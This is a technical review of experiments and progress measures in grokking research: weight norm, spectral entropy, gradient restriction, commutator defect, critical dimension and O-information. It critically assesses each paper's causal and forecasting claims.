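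In the ten main runs, which trained on half the table for modulus 97, the fall was almost perfectly exponential. The formula gave an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the measured average was 1,000. A harder test forecast the delay using only the norm at memorisation and the next 100 steps. Across 60 seeds, the forecasts were off by 35 per cent on average, and 57 of them were too long. They are genuine predictions, but they don't establish what causes the delay.

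The law also fits the learning-rate results poorly. If the norms stay the same, a tenfold cut in the learning rate should make grokking about ten times slower. In the experiments, cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the average from 1,760 steps to 100,350, a factor of 57. Changes in the norm at memorisation may account for some of the difference.

The clamp experiments raise a more basic problem for the law, because they show that networks can grok late with no fall in the norm. The law comes with a proof that a delay requires a higher norm at memorisation than after grokking. The experiments don't refute the proof, which covers idealised training in which weight decay is free to shrink the weights.

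Truong, Doan and colleagues regard the two results as complementary and say that the clamp confirms the norm as the "operative crossing variable". But the norm doesn't cross anything in the clamped runs, so it makes more sense to see it as controlling the speed of another process. Sparse parity is a further difficulty, because the group first counted the absence of grokking there as a success for the law, then observed grokking there in the later study.

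### Mixing the network's representations

A third paper from the group names a different driver. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how widely the activity just before the output layer is spread over different directions. Let pₖ be the share of the variation that lies along direction k, out of d directions. The spectral entropy is then

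H = −(sum of pₖ log pₖ) ÷ log d.

It is 1 when the variation is equal in every direction and 0 when all the variation lies along one direction. Calculating it requires no knowledge of the key frequencies or the finished network.

They trained one-layer transformers on 20 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97. Across ten seeds, the networks took an average of 14,360 steps to generalise, by which point the entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609. In five further runs, the entropy fell as the activity lined up with the waves of the addition algorithm (average correlation −0.82), so the entropy seems to track the formation of the circuit.

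They treat 0.609 as a critical threshold and say that every network crossed it an average of 1,020 steps before generalising. But the entropy at generalisation ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks must have generalised while still above the threshold. The figure of 1,020 steps refers to a sharp drop in entropy over a few measurements. Their headline forecasting error of 4.1 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because it applies to forecasts made just before the network generalises.

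To test causation, they mixed the representations during training. At every step, before calculating the loss, they replaced each example's activity with 90 per cent of its own and 10 per cent of another example's. All ten networks still grokked, but took about 5,000 steps longer on average (0.70 standard deviations, p = 0.044). This is weak evidence, because the test was one-sided, counting only differences in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. In the five further runs without mixing, the time to generalise ranged from 9,200 to 26,500 steps, so changing the seed alone can make a much larger difference.

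They then repeated the mixing while rescaling the weights so that the norm changed as it had in the original runs. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked, taking 22,664 steps on average, 8,304 more than without mixing. The difference was 1.55 standard deviations (p = 0.00005). The average leaves out the two networks that failed to generalise within 50,000 steps, so it understates the slowdown.

Mixing clearly slows grokking, and a change in the total norm can't be the whole reason. It is much less clear that entropy explains the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues say that mixing prevents the entropy from collapsing, but a short calculation suggests that it has almost no direct effect. If the examples in a batch are in random order, mixing multiplies the variation in every direction by the same factor, 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares pₖ and the entropy H stay the same. Mixing can therefore affect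 the entropy only by changing what the network learns.

The intervention also adds interference from an unrelated example to every answer, which could slow circuit formation for other reasons. Truong, Truong and colleagues acknowledge that altered gradients and side effects on AdamW might explain part of the delay, and they do not call the evidence causal in the strict sense.

### Do the norm and the entropy results conflict?

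Truong, Truong and colleagues conclude that the collapse in entropy, not the norm, is the main driver of delayed generalisation, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Mixing changed the delay while the norm stayed on its usual path, so something other than the norm matters. To show that the norm matters less, they would also have had to vary the norm while keeping the representations fixed. The clamp study varied the norm and found a much larger effect, with the time to generalise more than tripling between 1.00 and 1.15. Both interventions can lengthen the delay.

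The papers conflict over how the norm behaves. Two of them study one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97 with the same learning rate and weight decay. In one, which used half of the addition table for training, the squared norm fell from about 3,700 at memorisation to about 300 after generalisation. In the other, which used a fifth of the table, the norm rose, levelled off and was still high when the network generalised. The amount of data may explain the difference. But the networks whose norm did not fall had the longer delays, which is hard to reconcile with a law that defines the delay as the time the norm takes to fall.

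Results for networks without attention also conflict. Truong, Truong and colleagues trained one on addition modulo 41 and saw its entropy fall to 0.15, far below their threshold, while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They suggest that such networks lack a built-in tendency to learn waves. Yet the clamped networks in the later study had no attention either, and for modulus 41 all 12 seeds grokked at every norm tried. So the earlier network probably failed because of its training settings. Its failure still shows that low entropy doesn't guarantee generalisation, since activity can concentrate in directions useless for the task.

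### Restricting the direction of the gradient

Another way to intervene is to limit the directions in which the weights can move. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers modulo 97 and found that the attention weights moved mostly along a few directions. A single direction accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variation in their path. Xu then trained networks again and changed the gradient from step 500 onwards:

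new gradient = part inside the subspace + (1 − s) × part outside it.

The subspace consisted of 16 main directions from an earlier run, and s set the strength of the restriction. At s = 0.75, networks on four arithmetic tasks took 20 to 25 per cent longer to generalise. At s = 1, none of the 12 runs (three seeds on each task) generalised.

The experiment kept movement along these 16 learned directions and removed the rest, so it shows that the 16 directions are not enough for grokking. Xu infers that grokking requires movement along them, but testing that would have meant blocking them and leaving the others open. In Xu's control, networks confined to 16 random directions also failed to generalise, which makes the result at full strength even less informative. A network with about 290,000 parameters probably can't learn the task in any subspace that small.

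Xu relies on the weaker restrictions to show that the learned directions are special, since partial restriction to random directions changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps. This control isn't a fair comparison either. A random 16-dimensional subspace contains less than 1 per cent of the length of a typical gradient in such a network. At s = 0.75, the random restriction therefore mostly just divides the whole gradient by four, and AdamW adjusts its steps to cancel almost all of that reduction. A better control would use other directions that contain as much of the gradient as the learned ones.

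Xu also tested a possible progress measure, the commutator defect. It measures how much the final weights differ when the order of two training batches is swapped, which indicates how curved the loss surface is. In all 12 ordinary runs, the defect began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Xu then repeatedly pushed the weights in the direction of this difference, with pushes 50 to 500 times as large as a normal gradient step. All 27 runs generalised at about the usual time. A quantity can thus rise before every case of generalisation without providing a way to change when it happens. The test isn't conclusive, however, because pushing the weights in that direction needn't make the surface more curved.

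### Starting with part of the solution

If grokking is delayed because the network is building a suitable structure, a network that starts with some of that structure should generalise sooner. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this in *Grokking Tickets* using a lottery ticket, a small subset of a network's connections that researchers pick out after training and then train again from the start. According to Truong, Doan and colleagues, such a sparse subnetwork generalised faster than a full network with the same weight norm. The norm therefore can't be all that matters. But having fewer connections may also make it harder for a network to memorise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the right structure.

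Two experiments from the work on feature learning supplied structure more directly. Mallinar and colleagues built a circular arrangement into the inputs, which removed most of the delay, and Kumar and colleagues added a little of the final solution to the starting weights. But in all three experiments the researchers intervened before the network had memorised anything, so the results can't show whether strengthening a partly formed circuit would end the plateau early.

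### Sample sizes and independent evidence

Chance is unlikely to explain the main clamp result. With 16 seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the median at a multiple of 1.00 was 3,795 to 4,257 steps, and the median at 1.15 was 13,426. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond small networks and moduli up to 71. Chance is harder to rule out in the mixing experiment, because its first comparison used only ten seeds per group and the times varied greatly. More seeds would add little to Xu's experiments without better controls.

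The three papers on norm and entropy share three authors, so agreement among them isn't independent replication. Some outside support comes from Lyle and colleagues, who controlled the norm with a different method, and from Rupa (2026), who studied image classifiers. Rupa rescaled the size of the last layer's input features to 0.3 or 3 times its natural value and then released it. The size returned to normal and the timing of the later stage of training hardly changed, a result similar to that of the one-off rescaling in the grokking experiments. But Rupa studied a different phenomenon and did not hold the size fixed, so the experiment doesn't test the exponential relationship.

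### Changing the circuit itself

None of these experiments tests how changing the strength of a generalising circuit partway through training, with the total norm held fixed, affects the delay. Such a test would be most directly relevant to restricted and excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies only from saved checkpoints, so they did not test how the deletions would affect later training. Truong, Truong and colleagues say they could not design an experiment that separates the formation of waves from the fall in entropy, because training changes both together.

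Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, made a comparable change in a much simpler setting. The model is linear, with 60 parameters, fixed features and eight training examples. Some combinations of its parameters affect predictions for new inputs but not for the training examples. The training loss can't correct errors in these combinations, so only weight decay removes them, and the delay is the time this takes. At step 3,000, well after the model had fitted its data, Kim multiplied this leftover part by factors from 0.03 to 30. The training predictions stayed the same, and the delay changed by

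about 480 × log(factor) steps.

A leftover part ten times as large therefore adds about 1,100 steps. This matches the theory exactly, but the model is simple enough to solve, so Kim presents the match as a check on the algebra.

In this model, cleanup takes up the whole delay, and changing the amount to be cleaned away changes the delay by a predictable number of steps. But Kim changed only the part that has to disappear, rather than one that has to grow, and did not hold the total norm fixed. The model is linear, so its features never change and it has no equivalent of circuit formation, which took up most of the delay in Nanda and colleagues' main run. Kim also trained a nonlinear network on addition modulo 17, with a single seed per setting, and its delay depended on the training settings roughly as predicted. It is still unknown whether the rescaling result holds for such networks.

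The clamp experiments suggest how to run the missing test on modular addition. Because a clamped run and its control share their starting weights and data, an experimenter could train one network to the end, identify its key frequencies, then strengthen only those frequencies from an early checkpoint, shrinking the other weights to keep the norm the same. The experimenter would probably have to maintain this change over many steps, because when Truong, Doan and colleagues shrank the embedding, hidden or output weights once, by 20 per cent, the time to generalise changed by no more than about 3 per cent.

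## Which accounts each progress measure can tell apart

Two different processes can make a generalising circuit take over a network's output at the same speed. The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

In process A, the generalising part of the output has a constant size of 1. The memorising part starts at 99, and weight decay shrinks it at a rate of 0.001 per step. After t steps, the generalising part's share of the output is

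share = 1/(1 + 99 × e^(−0.001t)).

Process B has no weight decay. The output has a constant total size of 100, and a useful feature supplies 1 per cent of it at first. This share grows logistically, which means slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears 100 per cent:

growth per step = 0.001 × share × (1 − share).

Solving this equation gives the same formula as for process A, so in both cases the share passes one half at step log(99)/0.001, or about step 4,595. If the network answers correctly once the generalising part outweighs the rest, test accuracy jumps at that step in both cases.

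An experimenter could still tell the processes apart by measuring the absolute size of the generalising part, which at step 4,595 is still 1 in process A but has grown to 50 in process B. Doubling the weight decay would also distinguish them. Process A would then pass one half at about step 2,298, while process B with the same weight decay added would still take 4,595 steps, because in this example its growth rate doesn't come from weight decay.

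Restricted loss depends on the absolute size of the logits that the key frequencies produce, so it would stay flat in process A and fall in process B. In the main run by Nanda and colleagues, it began to fall before test loss did, so the removal of interference can't be the whole explanation in that run. The curve also has an inflection point where test loss starts to drop, which suggests that the circuit's growth changed pace around then. Excluded loss would rise in both processes, because the rest of the output shrinks in both, so it is less useful for telling them apart.

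Doubling the weight decay is a less conclusive test in a real network, where weight decay may also affect how fast features grow. In Pracher and colleagues' theory, features grow as in process B, yet doubling a weak weight decay halves the time to generalise, as in process A. A shorter delay under stronger weight decay is therefore weak evidence for cleanup unless the experimenter also measures the absolute size of the circuit.

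### What the four accounts predict

Most progress measures change before the jump whichever account is correct. The accounts differ mainly in how the measures should change, and the table shows these predictions for the period between fitting the training set and generalising. Some entries are inferences, because the researchers who proposed these accounts rarely discussed one another's measures. Fourier sparsity is the Gini coefficient of the weights over frequencies, and representation quality is Liu and colleagues' index, adapted to circles.

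| Measure | Circuit efficiency | Slow representations | Lazy to rich | Slingshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | falls as the general circuit gains weight | falls as the embeddings become ordered | flat, then falls | falls in steps after loss spikes |
| Excluded loss | rises as the memorising circuit shrinks | no prediction | flat, then rises | rises in steps after spikes |
| Fourier sparsity | rises as weight decay removes leftover weights | rises gradually | flat, then rises | rises mainly after spikes |
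| Weight norm | falls for logits of a given size | no prediction | may rise or fall | last layer grows, then stops |
| Kernel alignment | no prediction about timing | rises gradually | starts low, rises late | rises after spikes |
| Representation quality | no prediction about timing | rises gradually until the network generalises | flat, then rises | rises after spikes |
| Last-layer norm cycles | not needed | not needed | not needed | one before each improvement |

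Last-layer norm cycles are the only measure here that can distinguish one account, the slingshot account, from all the others without a further experiment, and they can only provide evidence against it. If a run groks without any cycles, slingshots aren't necessary for grokking, but a run with cycles may still have generalised for another reason.

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, excluded loss rose throughout circuit formation, which began at about step 1,400. If training had been lazy for most of the delay, with the network relying on its starting features, the key frequencies should have contributed little to its answers on the training set until much later. Lazy training could therefore describe the first 1,400 steps of that run, but probably not the next 8,000.

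Total weight norm distinguishes very few of the accounts. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of making a two-layer network lazier, multiplying its starting weights by σ and multiplying its output by α. The relative distance the weights moved and the final test loss both depended on σ²α, so doubling the starting weights had about the same effect as multiplying the output by four. An experiment that varies only the starting norm therefore can't show whether the norm matters in itself or only because it makes training lazy.

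The measures become more informative when the experimenter also changes something about training. The next table gives one such change for each measure.

| Measure | Added manipulation | Accounts it separates | How their predictions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | shrink the output scale, with learning rate and weight decay fixed | lazy to rich from slow representations | it falls earlier, or its timing stays the same |
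| Excluded loss | switch off weight decay after the network fits its training set | circuit efficiency from lazy to rich | its rise slows or stops, or it can continue |
| Fourier sparsity | replace weight decay with dropout | none | – |
| Weight norm | compare networks with equal logits on training sets of different sizes | circuit efficiency from the other three | only memorising networks need more norm as data grow, or no prediction |
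| Kernel alignment | choose labels that suit the starting kernel | lazy to rich from slingshots | the delay disappears, or it lasts until a spike |
| Representation quality | build the circle into the inputs | slow representations from slingshots | the delay shrinks, or it lasts until a spike |
| Last-layer norm cycles | repair the loss calculation | slingshots from the other three | the network generalises later or never, or it doesn't need the spikes |

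Several of these experiments have been done. Varma and colleagues made the norm comparison, and the result supported circuit efficiency. Mallinar and colleagues removed most of the delay by supplying circular structure, and Barron and colleagues found that networks with weight decay grokked sooner once the loss calculation was sound. The entry for Fourier sparsity is "none" because low sparsity doesn't count against any of the accounts. Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks grokked even though their weights were much less sparse than those of the other networks.

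Kernel alignment doesn't separate lazy training from circuit efficiency. Kumar and colleagues could produce or remove a delay by choosing the labels, but labels that suit the starting kernel also make a general solution quick to learn, so the circuit-efficiency account predicts no delay for them too. Ungrokking is a better test of circuit efficiency because the representation account doesn't explain it.

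### Accounts that do not compete

The accounts address different parts of the delay, so evidence for one is often not evidence against another. Lazy training, slow representation learning and circuit efficiency could all be true of the same run. The network would first fit its training data using its starting features, then build a better representation over thousands of steps, and finally lose the memorised solution.

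The accounts conflict on some points. The representation account predicts that features improve gradually from early in the delay, while a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account predicts that they stay almost fixed until shortly before the jump. Circuit efficiency and slingshots give different explanations for why a network keeps changing after its training loss is close to zero. The accounts also differ on whether test accuracy jumps because interference shrinks or because the general circuit grows, as processes A and B illustrate. The measures are most useful on these points, but restricted and excluded loss cover only some of them.

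### Separating the features from the output layer

Restricted and excluded loss also require knowledge of the algorithm that the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues thought that larger models would need measures that don't depend on the task. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, propose a set of these. They divide a network into an encoder φ, which turns an input x into a list of features, and a readout W, the final layer that turns the features into logits:

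f(x) = W φ(x).

Their main measure of the encoder is its critical dimension. All inputs with the same answer form a cloud of feature vectors. The researchers project pairs of clouds onto a few random directions and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension is roughly the number of directions at which the clouds remain separable half the time. Two pairs of clouds can be equally easy to separate with the best possible boundary, yet differ in how many random projections keep them separable. If the critical dimension is low, most projections keep them separable, so a readout can find a good boundary more easily.

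Chou and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks without attention on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. For addition, they used each unordered pair only once, so no network could answer an unseen sum by swapping the numbers in a training example. The critical dimension fell gradually during training. It completed 20 to 80 per cent of its total fall before test accuracy started to rise when measured on training examples, and 5 to 50 per cent when measured on test examples. They conclude that features improve slowly during the plateau, contrary to a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account.

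This counts against the strict reading, but less than the upper ends of those ranges suggest. The fall on training examples may only mean that the encoder has learnt to group the examples it memorised. The test figures matter more, and at 5 per cent the features hardly improved before the jump. Both ranges also include the time before the network fitted its training set, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement happened during the delay. Kumar and colleagues themselves reported that their transformer departs from lazy training early on.

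The results are compatible with a milder version of the account, in which the delay depends on how fast the features change. Some of Chou and colleagues' runs support it. Chou and colleagues say that a large starting scale for the output layer pushes a network towards rich training and a small one keeps it lazy, the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' theory. But the modular-addition transformers that Chou and colleagues trained grokked at a scale of 2 and didn't at 0.3, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. The training sets were the same size, but the network with the smaller scale also had a learning rate nearly seven times as high.

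Chou and colleagues also argue that the readout favours the training examples before grokking. Their evidence is the alignment between a table of the similarity φ(x) · φ(x′) for every pair of inputs and a table of which pairs have the same answer. Alignment was higher on training examples than on test examples, and the gap was usually largest after the model had fitted the training set but before grokking began. However, neither table includes the readout W. The gap shows that the encoder groups training examples by answer better than it groups unseen ones, which is evidence of memorisation in the features themselves.

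The comparison with networks that didn't grok is also weaker than it looks. The gap was much smaller in those networks, but most of them had more training data (for permutations, 75 per cent of the table instead of about 40). More data usually makes a network process training and test examples more similarly, whatever the cause of the delay.

A linear probe, which is a new readout fitted to the frozen features, is a better way to separate the encoder from the readout. It is like the output layer that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan refitted. A probe could help distinguish an account in which the representations form slowly from one in which the features are ready early and the output layer takes time to use them.

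Chou and colleagues used the probe to re-examine a well-known case of grokking on handwritten digits. *Omnigrok* had produced it with unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 images. During the plateau, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the features were getting worse. Both signs disappeared, along with the delay, when they used normal starting weights and 10,000 images. They call the original case spurious. It still meets the usual definition of grokking, since test accuracy rises long after training accuracy, but the delay seems to have a different cause than in modular addition.

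Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in their digits experiments by reducing the output scale while leaving the starting norm unchanged, and presented this as support for the lazy-to-rich account. But if the network was recovering from early damage to its features, the result might not apply to a network that builds new features throughout the plateau.

The decomposition does little to show what drives the improvement in features. All of Chou and colleagues' grokking runs used some weight decay, so a gradual fall in critical dimension could be caused by weight decay or by growth that would have happened without it. Repeating the measurement at several strengths of weight decay would begin to separate these two causes, if the probe and the critical dimension on test examples were both recorded during the delay.

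### Local complexity and O-information

Two other measures that don't require a known algorithm are even less useful for telling the accounts apart. One is local complexity, which describes how sharply a network's output bends near the data. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the network computes a linear formula within each of many small regions of its input space. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, mark out a tiny neighbourhood around each data point, usually in 25 random directions, and count the neurons that switch on or off inside it.

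In most of the networks Humayun and colleagues studied, this count falls, rises while the network fits its training set, and then falls again. During the final fall, the boundaries between regions move away from the data and towards the places where the network's answer changes. They report that this always began before the late improvement in accuracy, and they also saw it in a transformer trained on modular addition. But most of their runs concern a late rise in accuracy on inputs altered slightly to fool the network. In many of these runs, ordinary test accuracy had risen long before.

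Any process that replaces a memorised solution with a smoother one could produce the final fall. Stronger weight decay sometimes brought the fall forward and sometimes delayed it, so this result doesn't clearly support circuit efficiency. Humayun and colleagues say they don't know why the boundaries move so late, which leaves the delay unexplained. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes developing a theory of how linear regions change during training as an unsolved problem, even for shallow networks.

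O-information measures how a group of variables shares information. It is positive when the variables mostly repeat one another (redundancy) and negative when most of the information lies in combinations of them (synergy). Three copies of one coin flip have an O-information of +1 bit. Two independent flips and a third bit that records their parity have −1 bit, because no single bit gives any information about another, but any two determine the third.

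*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) uses information-theoretic measures to follow groups of neurons during training. It finds distinct phases before grokking and attributes the transition to synergy between neurons. It also finds that weight decay and the starting weights could strengthen the synergistic phase. Weight decay is central to the circuit efficiency account and the starting weights to the lazy training account, so these results don't favour either. They also don't show that synergy causes grokking, because both settings affect much else in the network.

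*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) reports a shift in the opposite direction. It studies a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, trained to classify pictures of clothing. The model's outputs became more redundant at the transition. Both findings can be correct, because one concerns neurons inside a network and the other concerns the outputs of a different kind of model. So a shift towards synergy or redundancy can't serve as a general sign of grokking unless we specify which variables are measured.

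O-information is also ambiguous because it gives only the net balance of synergy and redundancy, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. If a system contains both groups of three bits described above, their scores cancel to zero, which is also the score of six unrelated coin flips. A fall in O-information during training could therefore mean that synergy is growing or that redundancy is fading. In processes A and B, too, the balance changes in the same way for different reasons.

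### Does forecasting the jump support a cause?

A measure might separate the accounts if it could forecast the jump long in advance. The spectral-entropy forecasts of Truong, Truong and colleagues were accurate mainly just before the network generalised. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) looked for a much earlier warning in the commutator defect, a measure of sensitivity to batch order that Xu had already tracked on modular arithmetic. The new study adds two tasks, in which a transformer either translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions or counts the open brackets at each point in a string.

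Xu counts a warning when the defect first exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed floor of 20, and counts a network as grokked once its test accuracy has been at least 98 per cent for three checks in a row. On the command task, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and 11 of those 12 had a warning beforehand. On the bracket task, all 15 runs that grokked had a warning beforehand. In the slowest runs, the warning came within the first 5 per cent of the time to grokking.

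For the command task, Xu fits the lead time, the number of steps between warning and grokking, with the formula

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18.

The formula explains 99 per cent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Its exponent is above 1, and Xu interprets this to mean that the warning comes proportionally earlier in slower runs. Xu finds similar exponents for brackets and modular arithmetic.

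Most of this fit comes from how lead time is defined. It is the grokking step minus the warning step, so when the warning comes early, the two sides of the formula are almost the same number. If the warning had come at step 1,000 in all 11 runs, regardless of what happened later, fitting the same kind of formula to Xu's grokking steps would give an exponent of 1.21 and explain 98.5 per cent of the variation, which is about as good a fit as the commutator defect gives.

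The formula also can't be used directly to forecast grokking, because the grokking step is one of its inputs. For the slowest command run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 139,000 steps, which would place the warning before the start of training.

In individual runs, the warning is a poor guide to when grokking will happen. Two command runs at the same learning rate had their warning at step 1,500, but one grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500. Three bracket runs with the same settings had their warning at step 200 and grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The lead time also depends on the accuracy threshold. If grokking only requires reaching 95 per cent accuracy, without staying there, the bracket run that grokked at step 2,900 counts as grokking at step 600, which cuts its lead from 2,700 steps to 400.

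A useful warning should also not occur in runs that never generalise. Xu reports no false positives among six runs without weight decay, on the grounds that none of them grokked. But a false positive is a warning in a run that doesn't grok, so the count should be how many of those six runs crossed the warning threshold. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that never grokked. That is well above the tenfold growth the threshold requires, although the threshold also has a fixed floor, which may have prevented some false alarms.

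Even a reliable forecast would not show whether the defect helps cause grokking, so Xu also tried changing the defect. On the bracket task, a single push intended to increase it cut the time to grokking from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On the command task, the same kind of push prevented grokking, while repeated small amounts of noise seemed to speed it up. Similar pushes had made no difference on modular arithmetic. Attempts to suppress the defect slowed or prevented grokking on both new tasks.

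The evidence for these effects is uneven. Xu says noise made grokking on the command task 32 per cent faster than in the fastest ordinary run, but the reported times are 8,500 steps with noise and 9,500 without, a difference of 11 per cent. On the bracket task, one suppression method raised the time to 4,500 steps, which is within the range of the three ordinary runs with different seeds. On the command task, a penalty meant as gentle suppression stopped grokking, while the supposedly stronger method only delayed it. This is hard to explain if both methods work by reducing the same quantity.

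These interventions also change more than the defect. Noise can help a network leave a poor solution, and removing part of the gradient can stop it from learning anything new. The main grokking runs all used a weight decay of 1, which further limits their use in choosing between accounts. An early rise in the defect is compatible with circuit efficiency, slow representations and a late change in features, because each could make the order of batches matter more as the network reorganises itself.

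Timing can be more useful for ruling out a cause. In modular arithmetic, the movement of the weights became less concentrated along one direction before grokking, so this change looked like a possible precursor too. Xu saw the same order on the bracket task. On the command task, however, the movement was still becoming more concentrated as the network generalised, and started to spread out only afterwards. The spreading therefore can't have caused the network to generalise on the command task, though it may still contribute on the other two.
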